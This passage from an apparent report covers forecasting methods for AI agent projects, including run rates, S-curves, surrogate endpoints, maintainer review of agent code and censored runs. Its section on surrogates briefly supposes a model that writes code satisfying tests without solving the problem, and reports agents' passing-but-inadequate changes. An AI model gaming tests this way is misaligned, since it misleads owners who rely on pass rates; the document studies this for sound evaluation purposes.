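The translation project has a budget of $10,000. The agent has translated a quarter of the files, worth $2,500, and has spent $2,000, so the index is 2,500/2,000, or 1.25, and the estimated final cost is $8,000. But this estimate counts all of those files as finished, and only half of their tests pass. If the owner counts only half the files' value, the index falls to 1,250/2,000, or 0.625, and the estimated final cost rises to $16,000, which is $6,000 over budget.

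The stricter count could change the owner's decision. With $14,000 still to spend and a 60% chance of success, leaving the run alone is worth 0.6 × $40,000 − $14,000 = $10,000 on average, compared with $18,000 for moving the budget to another task. To finish within the original budget, the agent would have to earn (10,000 − 1,250)/(10,000 − 2,000) = $1.09 of value per dollar from now on, up from $0.63 so far. Project managers call this required rate the to-complete performance index.

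Researchers disagree about how soon the cost performance index settles. Christensen and Heise (1993), in *Cost Performance Index Stability*, studied 155 American defence contracts and found that once 20% of the work was complete, the index generally stayed within 10% of its value at that point. Many managers took this to mean that a project over budget at that point will not recover. Henderson and Zwikael (2008), in *Does Project Performance Stability Exist?*, tested the rule on smaller commercial projects in Britain, Israel and Australia and found that the index often did not settle until about 80% of the work was complete.

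Stability that late is of little use, and some of it is arithmetic. If a project is exactly on budget after four-fifths of the work, the last fifth would have to cost 56% more than planned to lower the index by 10%. After only one-fifth of the work, a 14% overrun on the rest would lower it by the same amount. Stability from that point on would be a real pattern, but it may be limited to large contracts, where overruns on many separate pieces of work can average out. A ten-day agent project is closer in size to the commercial projects.

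It is especially hard to measure how much of a software project is finished. *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management* (Abdel-Hamid, 1988) examines projects whose reported progress follows the plan until it reaches 80% or 90% and then almost stops. Using a simulation of a NASA software project, Abdel-Hamid traced this pattern to a combination of managers underestimating the work and judging progress by the time or money spent while there is little finished software to inspect.

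Suppose a manager plans 100 days for a project that needs 150, and reports progress as days spent divided by days planned. On day 90 the report shows 90%, but only 60% of the work is complete. The last "10%" then takes 60 days. An agent that reports progress against its own task list can make the same mistake, because the list leaves out problems the agent hasn't discovered yet.

### Correcting for late arrivals

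At the end of a year, insurers have only part of that year's final claims on file, because people report some accidents months or years later. The chain-ladder method estimates the rest from how claims from earlier years grew. The table shows total claims in millions of dollars at the end of 2025, with forecasts in italics. It assumes that no claims arrive after the third year.

| Year of accident | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
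|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 160 | 176 |
| 2024 | 140 | 200 | *220* |
| 2025 | 110 | *165* | *181.5* |

Combined claims for the two earlier years grew by a factor of (160 + 200)/(100 + 140) = 1.5 from the first column to the second. Only 2023 has a figure in the third column, and its claims grew by a factor of 176/160 = 1.1 from the second. The forecast for 2025 is therefore $110 million × 1.5 × 1.1 = $181.5 million. A run-rate projection of $110 million a year for three years would give $330 million.

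The chain ladder assumes that every year follows the same pattern, not that the pace is constant. That assumption fails if the insurer starts processing claims faster. Suppose $20 million of the $110 million would previously have arrived in the second year. The correct forecast is then 90 × 1.65 = $148.5 million, so the chain ladder's forecast is $33 million too high. Insurers who distrust an unusual first year can use the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method, which estimates the claims still to come from a prior expectation. If they expected a total of $150 million for 2025, the usual pattern implies that 39% of it, or $59 million, is still to come. Adding the $110 million on file gives a forecast of $169 million.

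An owner can use finished projects in the same way. Suppose earlier ten-day translations had a quarter of their files finished after 1.4 days, because the agents did the easy files first. The current project took two days to get that far. If it continues to take 1.43 times as long, it will finish in about 14 days. The run rate gave eight days, so a project that seemed two days ahead of the usual ten may be four days behind. This estimate would be too short if a new model were much faster on easy files but no faster on hard ones. Faster claims processing distorts claims projections for the same reason.

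### The shape of the curve

Without finished projects to compare with, the forecaster has to assume a curve. Suppose an agent scores 40% on a set of tasks with a budget of 1 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and 60% with 10 million. All the curves in the table pass through both results.

| Assumed curve | Tokens needed for 80% |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 19 million |
| Power law: ten times the tokens multiplies the score by 1.5 | 51 million |
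| Logarithmic: ten times the tokens adds 20 points | 100 million |
| S-curve in the logarithm of tokens, levelling off at 100% | 162 million |
| The same S-curve, levelling off at 90% | 326 million |
| The same S-curve, levelling off at 75% | Never |

The two results cannot show which curve is right. *Metrics of Agent Ability* (METR, 2026) describes the logarithmic curve and the power law as common patterns, but warns that there may be no consistent relationship.

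The most extensive measurements over time come from ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 tasks in areas such as software engineering, science and mathematics. Five models worked on each task for 12 hours, three times each. The average of the best scores so far closely followed an S-curve in the logarithm of time,

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where S_max is the level that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half that level, and β is its steepness. The researchers' explanation is that solving one part of a task helps with the parts connected to it. Progress is slow at first because few parts are available to build on, and slow at the end because few remain. If x is the share solved, its growth per unit of log time is βx(1 − x), which gives this curve.

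Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours and 45.7 after four. A straight line through those scores predicts 72.5 points at 12 hours, and a logarithmic curve predicts 56.3. The actual average was 51.3. The S-curve has three unknowns, so fitting it requires a third score. With the eight-hour average of 49.8 added, it predicts 51.3 at 12 hours and levels off at about 54. In the researchers' own test, S-curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted average scores for the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point for all five models.

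These forecasts are for averages over many tasks. Scores on single tasks can stay level for hours, jump or fall, and the curve fits steadily worse as the average includes fewer tasks. The curve could help a company predict what an extra six hours would add across 100 projects, but it would be much less reliable for any one of them.

### Early leads that faded

An early lead can also be a poor guide to which worker will do better in the end. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, November 2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same seven machine-learning research tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but with eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, divided among several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent.

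METR later offered an explanation in *Expenditure Horizon*. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement may find those quickly and then run out, so doubling its budget does not double the gain. To measure this, METR (2026) ran six agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. The agents spent more than $10,000, but METR estimates that they were more cost-effective than people only up to a budget of $0 to $3,000, depending on the model.

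The crossing point moves as models improve. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* cites Anthropic's figures showing that the newer Opus 5 needs 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance. METR expects that agents' gains will eventually stop shrinking faster than people's, and then there will be no crossing point. The human lead in the 2024 results may not hold for current models, but choosing a winner after two hours is still risky.

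The NanoGPT runs also showed how luck can look like steady progress. METR's raw curves recorded each agent's best training time so far, which can never get worse. All the curves showed progress, but when METR measured the final programs again, those from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were no faster than the starting program.

Suppose an agent tries many changes that do nothing, and each measured time varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.5%. The best of ten measurements will look about 0.8% faster than the true time, the best of 100 about 1.3% and the best of 1,000 about 1.6%. These apparent gains shrink as they would on a logarithmic curve, even though the program has not improved. Measuring the best version again removes the false gain.

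Scores can also fall when an agent gets more time. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tested ten models on four data-science competitions with limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes. In only 23 of the 40 combinations of model and competition did scores never worsen as the limit rose. If time made no difference, about seven would do so by chance. More time seems to have helped overall, but projections for particular models were risky. The instructions also changed with the time limit, and each score was the median of only five successful runs, so some of the drops may not have been caused by the extra time.

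### The last part of a large program

Two software projects from early 2026 show how the remaining work can differ from the finished work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 agents worked in parallel on a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. They wrote about 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried.

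At that rate, the last 1% of the tests would cost about $200, but some of the remaining problems were much harder. The compiler still relied on GCC, an established compiler, for a small part of the code needed to start Linux on ordinary PCs. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those from GCC with all optimisation turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such limitations but did not fully succeed. New features and fixes often broke parts that already worked.

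The pace had also depended on having many separate problems to solve. While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could choose a different one. When the agents started on the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes, so running 16 of them didn't help. Carlini got them working in parallel again by letting GCC compile most of the kernel's files, which left each agent with different files to fix.

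Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported in January 2026 that its agents had written more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Developers who downloaded the code found that it did not compile, and some disputed how much of the browser was new, since it used existing libraries. After Cursor fixed the build, the browser displayed real web pages, with visible faults. The line count was a poor basis for a forecast because nobody knew how many lines a finished browser would need, or how many of those already written would be kept.

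For some large software projects, projecting from agents' record on shorter tasks would have been too pessimistic. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member wrote that agents had done projects such as a browser and a C compiler "not perfectly, but better than most people expected". The agents also did better than their measured time horizon suggested. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes half the time. But these projects were unusually well specified. A compiler's developers can compare its output with that of an existing compiler, while many other projects have nothing similar to check against.

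### Code that becomes harder to extend

Early decisions can slow down later work even if the early work passes every test. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages. At each stage the agent received new requirements and had to extend its earlier code without seeing the tests or the later requirements.

One problem asks for a program that searches source code. The first stage covers only Python, the second adds two languages, and the fifth adds three more. An agent that writes Python-specific rules throughout the program may do well at the first stage and then have to rewrite much of the program twice. A more general design would make the later stages easier, but it would not raise the agent's score on a test of the first stage.

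On average, the share of stages at which agents passed all the tests of core features fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, while the cost per stage rose by a factor of 2.2. If the cost per stage of a five-stage project rises evenly from $1.00 to $2.20, the total is $8.00, which is 60% more than the $5.00 projected from the first stage.

The researchers also measured "structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity in functions that are already complicated. It rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human-maintained projects. In one run, one function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. Instructions to write cleaner code lowered erosion at the start but generally did not stop it from growing.

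The drop in pass rates measures more than decay. Later stages may require harder features, and if an agent crashed partway through a problem, all its remaining stages counted as failures. To separate decay from difficulty, researchers could give an agent the same late stage twice, once with its own code and once with a clean program that meets the same earlier requirements. Whether decay or difficulty is the cause, the rising cost matters to the owner because a forecast based on the first stage would leave it out.

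### Slow starts that pay off

A run-rate projection can also lead an owner to stop a good run. Suppose two agents each have 100 files to translate. Agent A translates ten a day and finishes in ten days. Agent B spends three days building a tool and then translates 25 files a day, so it finishes in seven.

At the end of day three, A has translated 30 files and B none. After day four, B has 25 files, and at its average rate so far it would take 16 days in total. It catches up with A on day five. If B's owner had allowed ten days, it would be more useful on day three to ask whether B can translate all 100 files in the seven days left, which requires about 14 a day. The owner could have B run its tool on a few files, including hard ones. If the tool works only on the easy ones, the three days may have been wasted.

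One run in *EdgeBench* had a similar pattern. A GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce a published analysis of a gravitational wave produced by two black holes. It spent most of its first 11 submissions building a stable program that it could score and improve, and those submissions added only 4.5 points. Later, broad changes to the signal processing stopped helping, and the detailed scores showed that the main weakness was in the calculated motion of the black holes. The agent concentrated on that between the fourth and fifth hours and gained about 7 of the 24 points it added over the 12-hour run. A projection from the plateau just before that hour would have missed this gain.

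Stopping a slow run also discards what the agent has learned. On 17 *EdgeBench* tasks, Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points when it worked continuously for 12 hours, but 36.1 when it made six separate two-hour attempts and kept the best result. Restarting an agent every time it seems stuck may therefore produce a worse result for the same computing time.

Planning can help in a similar way. In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) studied agents that repeatedly change their own code and test the result. Their version first forecasts what a change will do, and revises the change once if it predicts a poor result. Forecasting uses tokens that could have gone to more tests, but with the same total number of tokens, the median score on a coding measure that rewards early improvement was 10.9% higher with forecasting than without it.

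The deadline can affect how much preparation an agent does at the start. METR notes in *Metrics of Agent Ability* that a worker with a week may choose a different strategy from one with a day, though the size of this effect in practice is unclear. If an agent knows it has ten days, its owner should compare its second day with the second day of other ten-day runs, because comparing it with finished two-day runs could make sensible preparation look like failure.

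### When a run rate is usable

Run rates work best when the work consists of many similar units and someone can check each one with little effort. Converting 1,000 records to a new format is a good example, especially if the agent takes them in random order. If the agent chooses the order itself, the owner can sort the records by difficulty and project each group separately. Suppose an agent has converted 200 of 800 easy records in one day and ten of 200 hard ones in another. At the overall rate of 105 a day, the whole job would take about ten days. Projecting the groups separately gives four days for the easy records and 20 for the hard ones, or 24 in all.

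METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents completed software projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were much weaker when the work required strategic judgement. A run rate is hard to interpret when the work requires such judgement, because a week of apparent progress can depend on one bad early decision.

The projection must also allow for rework. If a share r of finished units needs redoing, and the redone units fail at the same rate, the total work grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r). At 10% rework, the work takes about 11% longer than projected, and at 50% it takes twice as long. Rates that high are possible. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the changes by recent agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Some of those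 changes might need only small corrections, so the total work could be much less than double.

When the pace is known to change, the owner needs a completion curve from past runs of the same kind. That curve goes out of date when the model changes. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people used either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 to speed up a program for training a model. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those using Opus 4.6. A forecast for Fable 5 based on Opus 4.6's curve would have overestimated the time by about 80%.

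## Early measures that stand in for the outcome

The owner of the ten-day translation project can forecast when the last file will be done without knowing whether the program will be usable. On day two, the owner can see how many tests have passed. A surrogate is an early measure used in place of the outcome. Cancer doctors use tumour size in place of survival, schools use test scores in place of later earnings, and software teams use automated tests in place of months of real use.

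### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for surrogates in 1989. If a doctor already knows the surrogate, learning which treatment the patient had must not change the prediction of the outcome. With Y for the outcome, S for the surrogate and W for the treatment,

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

In software, the "treatment" might be the choice between agents A and B. Suppose 80% of A's programs that pass their tests are usable, as are 10% of those that fail. The criterion requires the same two percentages for B. If B meets it, the owner can compare the agents by their pass rates alone.

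Many surrogates meet only the weaker condition of correlating with the outcome. The invented figures below show why correlation is not enough. Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug for irregular heartbeats and another 1,000 go untreated.

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a regular heartbeat | 500 | 800 |
| Deaths among them | 25 (5%) | 80 (10%) |
| Patients with an irregular heartbeat | 500 | 200 |
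| Deaths among them | 75 (15%) | 40 (20%) |
| All deaths | 100 | 120 |

The drug gives 300 more patients a regular heartbeat, and in both groups patients with a regular heartbeat die less often. Yet the drug causes 20 extra deaths, because it also adds five percentage points to every treated patient's risk in some way that doesn't affect the heartbeat. A doctor who applied the untreated death rates to the treated patients would miss this added risk and expect 800 × 5% + 200 × 15% = 70 deaths. Heartbeat fails Prentice's criterion here, because patients with a regular heartbeat die twice as often if they took the drug.

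Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, as *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* explains. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes the same mechanism in cancer treatment, where a drug may shrink tumours but carry a long-term risk of lethal toxicity. If that risk grows in proportion to the benefit, a better result on the surrogate may not improve survival.

A surrogate can mislead even if the treatment has no side effects. Suppose an agent attempts 50 easy projects and 50 hard ones, and passes the tests on 80% of the easy projects and 20% of the hard ones. Whether or not they pass, 90% of the easy programs and 30% of the hard ones are usable. Overall, 39 of the 50 programs that pass are usable (78%), compared with 21 of the 50 that fail (42%), but only because programs for easy projects are more likely both to pass and to be usable. If a new agent passes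 every test on the same projects but is otherwise no better, we would predict from the first agent's record that 78 of its 100 programs will be usable, but the number will still be 60.

Statisticians call a hidden common cause like this a confounder. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how confounding can make estimates based on a surrogate too high. In the worst case, a change to an online service could increase short-term engagement but drive users away in the long run.

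### Drugs that improved the surrogate

The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats. CAST compared the drugs with a placebo in 1,498 patients who had at least six extra beats an hour. It compared only patients whose extra beats had responded to a drug in a preliminary phase, so the surrogate, the frequency of extra beats, had already improved.

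After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the risk of death was 2.5 times as high as on placebo (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). The risk of death from an abnormal heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, was 3.6 times as high. The review also warns that doctors have applied this result to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial did not study.

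Regulators sometimes accept a surrogate before they know the outcome. The US drug regulator can grant accelerated approval to a cancer drug that improves a surrogate, such as tumour size, on condition that the company runs another trial to confirm the benefit. Early approval may be worthwhile for patients who can't wait for a longer trial. But until the second trial's results are in, doctors don't know whether the drug helps patients live longer.

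### Combining several early measures

A treatment may affect the outcome in several ways, and a single surrogate is likely to miss some of them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine many short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. The surrogate index is

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

the average outcome of past cases with early measures s and background characteristics x. The analyst estimates this relationship from past cases and uses it to predict outcomes for the treated and untreated groups in a new experiment. The difference between the two average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

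For example, suppose that in past software projects, the chance that users adopted the program was 0.3 percentage points higher for each extra percentage point of tests passed, and 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point on a 100-point code review. A new agent raises the pass rate by 20 percentage points but lowers the review score by 6 points. The index predicts that the chance of adoption will rise by 0.3 × 20 − 0.5 × 6 = 3 percentage points. Without the index, the owner would have to guess how to weigh the lower review score against the higher pass rate.

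The method depends on three assumptions. First, no hidden factor can influence both who gets the treatment and how they do. Random assignment ensures this. Second, the early measures must together satisfy Prentice's criterion. Third, they must predict the outcome in the same way in the past cases as in the new experiment, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. A World Bank blog post describes a case where comparability would be doubtful, in which the short-term effects of job training are measured in Guatemala and Mexican records are used to predict the long-term effects.

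*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a variant of the standard method for cases with hidden confounders. In the standard method, the analyst can't test Prentice's criterion or comparability, because the available data lack the treatment for past cases and the outcome for new ones.

### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested the index on an experiment whose outcome they already knew. GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s, helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, a randomised trial compared 4,405 people in the programme with 1,040 who were not eligible for its services. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set that result aside, built the index from the records of 13,725 people in three other Californian locations, and used it to try to predict the nine-year effect from Riverside's early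 data.

| Quarters of early data | Early effect carried forward | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The middle column shows the estimate if the average effect so far lasts, as in a run-rate projection. It is far too high after six quarters because the programme's effect faded. The index is much more accurate because it includes what usually happened later to people with similar early records. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), on how companies judge the lasting effects of their experiments, calls the simpler method an "autosurrogate". Some companies multiply the early effect by a conversion factor before projecting it forward.

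The researchers had the full data, so they could also check the assumptions. Among people with the same first-quarter record, those in the programme later had employment rates 5.2 percentage points higher, so the early measures missed much of the effect. Among people with the same six-quarter record, the difference was only 0.4 points. Comparability did not hold exactly, as people in Riverside had employment rates about 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same six-quarter record, a larger gap than chance would easily explain. A constant gap would not bias the estimated effect, since it lowers the treated and untreated groups equally and cancels out.

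The agreement is impressive, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. If the analysts drop Prentice's criterion, six quarters of data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. If they drop comparability instead, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. They also would not have known in advance that six quarters were enough. After two quarters, the index gave an estimate of 3.3 points, about half the true effect. Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that later researchers know which early measures to collect.

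*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) also reports success in choosing which newspaper subscribers should receive discounts. After the first month, estimates from an index were indistinguishable from the effect on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing subscribers by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the newspaper's existing practice.

### When the treatment works in a new way

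Athey and colleagues use online advertising to show how an index can fail. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. A misleading headline can attract many clicks from people who have no interest in buying. An index fitted to the old advertisements would then predict too many sales. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index would reduce the error, because people who clicked by mistake soon leave.

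A new AI model can cause the same problem. Suppose the old model passed the tests on half its projects, and 80% of its passing programs and 10% of its failing ones were usable, so 45% were usable overall. The new model passes on 90%. If the old rates still held, 73% of its programs would be usable (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10%). But the new model may pass more often partly because it writes code that satisfies the tests without solving the whole problem. If only 60% of its passing programs are usable, the overall figure is 55%. That is an improvement of 10 percentage points, when the owner expected 28.

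The owner can check this by finishing a few projects with the new model. If the old rate of 80% still holds, about 16 of 20 programs that pass their tests should be usable. If only 12 or fewer are, the owner has reason to doubt the old rate, because it would produce so few only 3% of the time. This check takes much less work than collecting a new set of past cases, but it would not detect a small change.

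### Passing tests and usable software

Automated tests check whether a program gives the right result in particular cases, but usually not whether other people can understand and maintain the code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours each. An AI agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests the developers had written.

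The agent's code passed all those tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts in detail and found none that the projects could have used without further work. All four that had passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one still got the core function wrong. Problems other than core function errors were about as common in the attempts that had failed the tests, so passing was little evidence that an attempt was free of them.

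Attempts that passed were still closer to usable. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix one, while its figures imply about 48 minutes for an attempt that failed. These are rough estimates from a few cases, and large, mature projects have unusually strict standards.

For its larger study, which found that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. Maintainers' judgments are therefore noisy too, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

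Scores based on maintainers' decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than scores based on tests after the adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. The maintainers' scores also seemed to rise more slowly from one model to the next, but that difference depended on which models METR included.

A passing test implied different things for different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing code didn't properly solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many changes that would previously have failed the tests passed, and their only fault was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, while GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models. An index fitted to one of these models could overestimate or underestimate another's results.

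METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt each, while human developers normally revise their work after review. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems.

Tests can also reject good work. METR found this on only one of the 27 problems it checked, but OpenAI warns that tests from real projects can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommended replacing the benchmark because of contamination, meaning models may have seen its problems or solutions in training. A model that remembers a solution can pass the test without being able to solve a similar new problem.

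Some newer benchmarks, such as Cognition's FrontierCode, grade code changes by whether a maintainer would merge them. This is closer to what a project's owner wants, but a maintainer's approval is still a surrogate if the outcome is how well the software works a year later.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Researchers often have to choose an idea before there is anything to test, so they rely on how promising it looks. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how reliable such judgements are once someone carries out the idea. The study used 24 ideas from an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human researchers, all about new ways to prompt language models. Other experts had already scored the written proposals. The team randomly assigned each idea to one of 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and wrote a short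 paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing whether the ideas came from a person or a model.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas began with higher scores than the human ideas on all four measures and ended with lower ones. Their effectiveness scores fell 1.8 points more than those of the human ideas (p = 0.003), and their overall scores fell 1.3 points more (p = 0.004). The human ideas' lead at the end was not statistically significant when each idea counted as one data point. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas' early advantage disappeared, but not that the human ideas were better.

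The early scores also did not reliably predict which ideas within each group would do best. The correlation between the overall scores before and after was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas. These figures are imprecise because there were so few projects. For the 24 AI ideas, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.48 to 0.32, so the early scores may have had some predictive value, but a strong link is unlikely.

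Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting that would be. Once results were available, reviewers could see weak improvements, missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Some proposals included work that the researchers could not deliver. One AI idea included a plan for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer praised this plan as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, but excluding those ideas from the analysis did not change the main result.

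A proposal's score was a poor surrogate by Prentice's criterion, because the source of the idea still affected the outcome after accounting for the score. Funding the highest-scoring proposals would have favoured the AI ideas for an advantage that didn't last. Ideas from newer models, or about other kinds of research, might hold up better.

### Predicting which idea will work

Results can be predictable even when people have difficulty judging proposals. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a model descriptions of two competing methods and asked which would do better on most of a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs from published papers and added a tool that searched earlier research. On 1,585 later pairs, the system chose correctly 77% of the time. Leading models of the time without this training did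 no better than chance, even with the same search tool.

On a harder set of 45 pairs about language models, the system was right on 29 (64.4%), while the majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%). To test whether the system relied on superficial features, such as a longer description or a more recent method, the researchers had a language model suggest hundreds of them. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% when a suggested feature pointed to the right answer and 68.5% when it did not. The system may have used some of these features, but they do not explain most of its success.

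The most relevant test used unpublished projects from the study by Si and colleagues. The system correctly predicted whether a new idea would beat an existing method in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Coin tosses would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence. Always choosing the existing method might also have scored above 50% if most of the new ideas failed.

Even modest accuracy could save a lot of work. Suppose a laboratory has 100 pairs of competing ideas, and each idea takes 103 hours to try. Trying both ideas in every pair takes 20,600 hours and finds all 100 of the better ideas, or 4.9 per 1,000 hours. Trying only the idea the system ranks higher takes half as long and, at 64% accuracy, finds 64 of them, or 6.2 per 1,000 hours. The laboratory would miss the other 36, which matters if one of them is far more valuable than the rest.

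Si and colleagues' reviewers gave each proposal a general score, while Wen and colleagues' system learned from thousands of actual results and then predicted which of two methods would do better on stated benchmarks. That training resembles fitting a surrogate index because it links a proposal's features to its later results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that smaller models with such training could match or beat leading models, but it did not test how much they would help researchers choose ideas in practice.

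*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) came closer to that test, with more than 2,600 records of AI experiments in nine research settings. Giving models knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27. The researchers then let agents use these predictions to choose a limited number of experiments over several rounds. The agents' best improvement was 15.8% larger with knowledge from the same setting and 11.6% larger with knowledge from other settings.

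## Runs cut short by a budget, and the risk of failure over time

Many agent runs reach their token budget and stop before the work is finished. For example, an agent might use its whole budget of 2.5 million tokens and still be fixing errors in a program. This run is a failure if the owner wants to know whether the agent can finish such programs within that budget. But if the owner wants to know whether it can finish them at all, the run is censored, because we know only that success would take more than 2.5 million tokens.

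Counting censored runs as failures makes an agent look worse than it is. Suppose an agent does ten runs on similar tasks. Three succeed after 1 million tokens, and two reach a limit of 2 million while still working. The other five have a limit of 5 million, and two succeed after 4 million while three reach the limit. If every unfinished run counts as a failure, the success rate is 50%.

The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard one for censored data, instead multiplies together the chances of remaining unfinished at each point where a run succeeds. After 1 million tokens, seven of the ten runs are unfinished. At 4 million, five runs are still under observation, and three of them remain unfinished. The chance of remaining unfinished is therefore 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so the chance of success within 5 million tokens is 58%. This assumes that the two runs with the smaller budget would have done as well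 as the five that continued. The method gives no estimate beyond 5 million tokens, because the last three runs could have been about to succeed or permanently stuck.

### Longer tasks run out of tokens first

A fixed budget lowers results most on long tasks. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of research at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any tested agent needed to solve it. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend, which excludes tasks that no agent solved.

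If an hour-long task takes 1 million tokens and token use grows in proportion to task length, a budget of 2.5 million is enough for tasks of up to two and a half hours, and 50 million for tasks of up to 50 hours. With the smaller budget, an evaluator would record a failure on every ten-hour task, however capable the agent was. AISI reports that no model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. That task is a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

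In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of larger budgets directly. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 5 and 30 million tokens per run on five sets of tasks, and ran each task ten times per model. When an agent's record grew too long for the model to read, a summary replaced the older part. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In half of the runs, the researchers told the agent after each submission whether the answer was correct. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the largest in common use to the researchers' limit.

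| Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (computer work by text command) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
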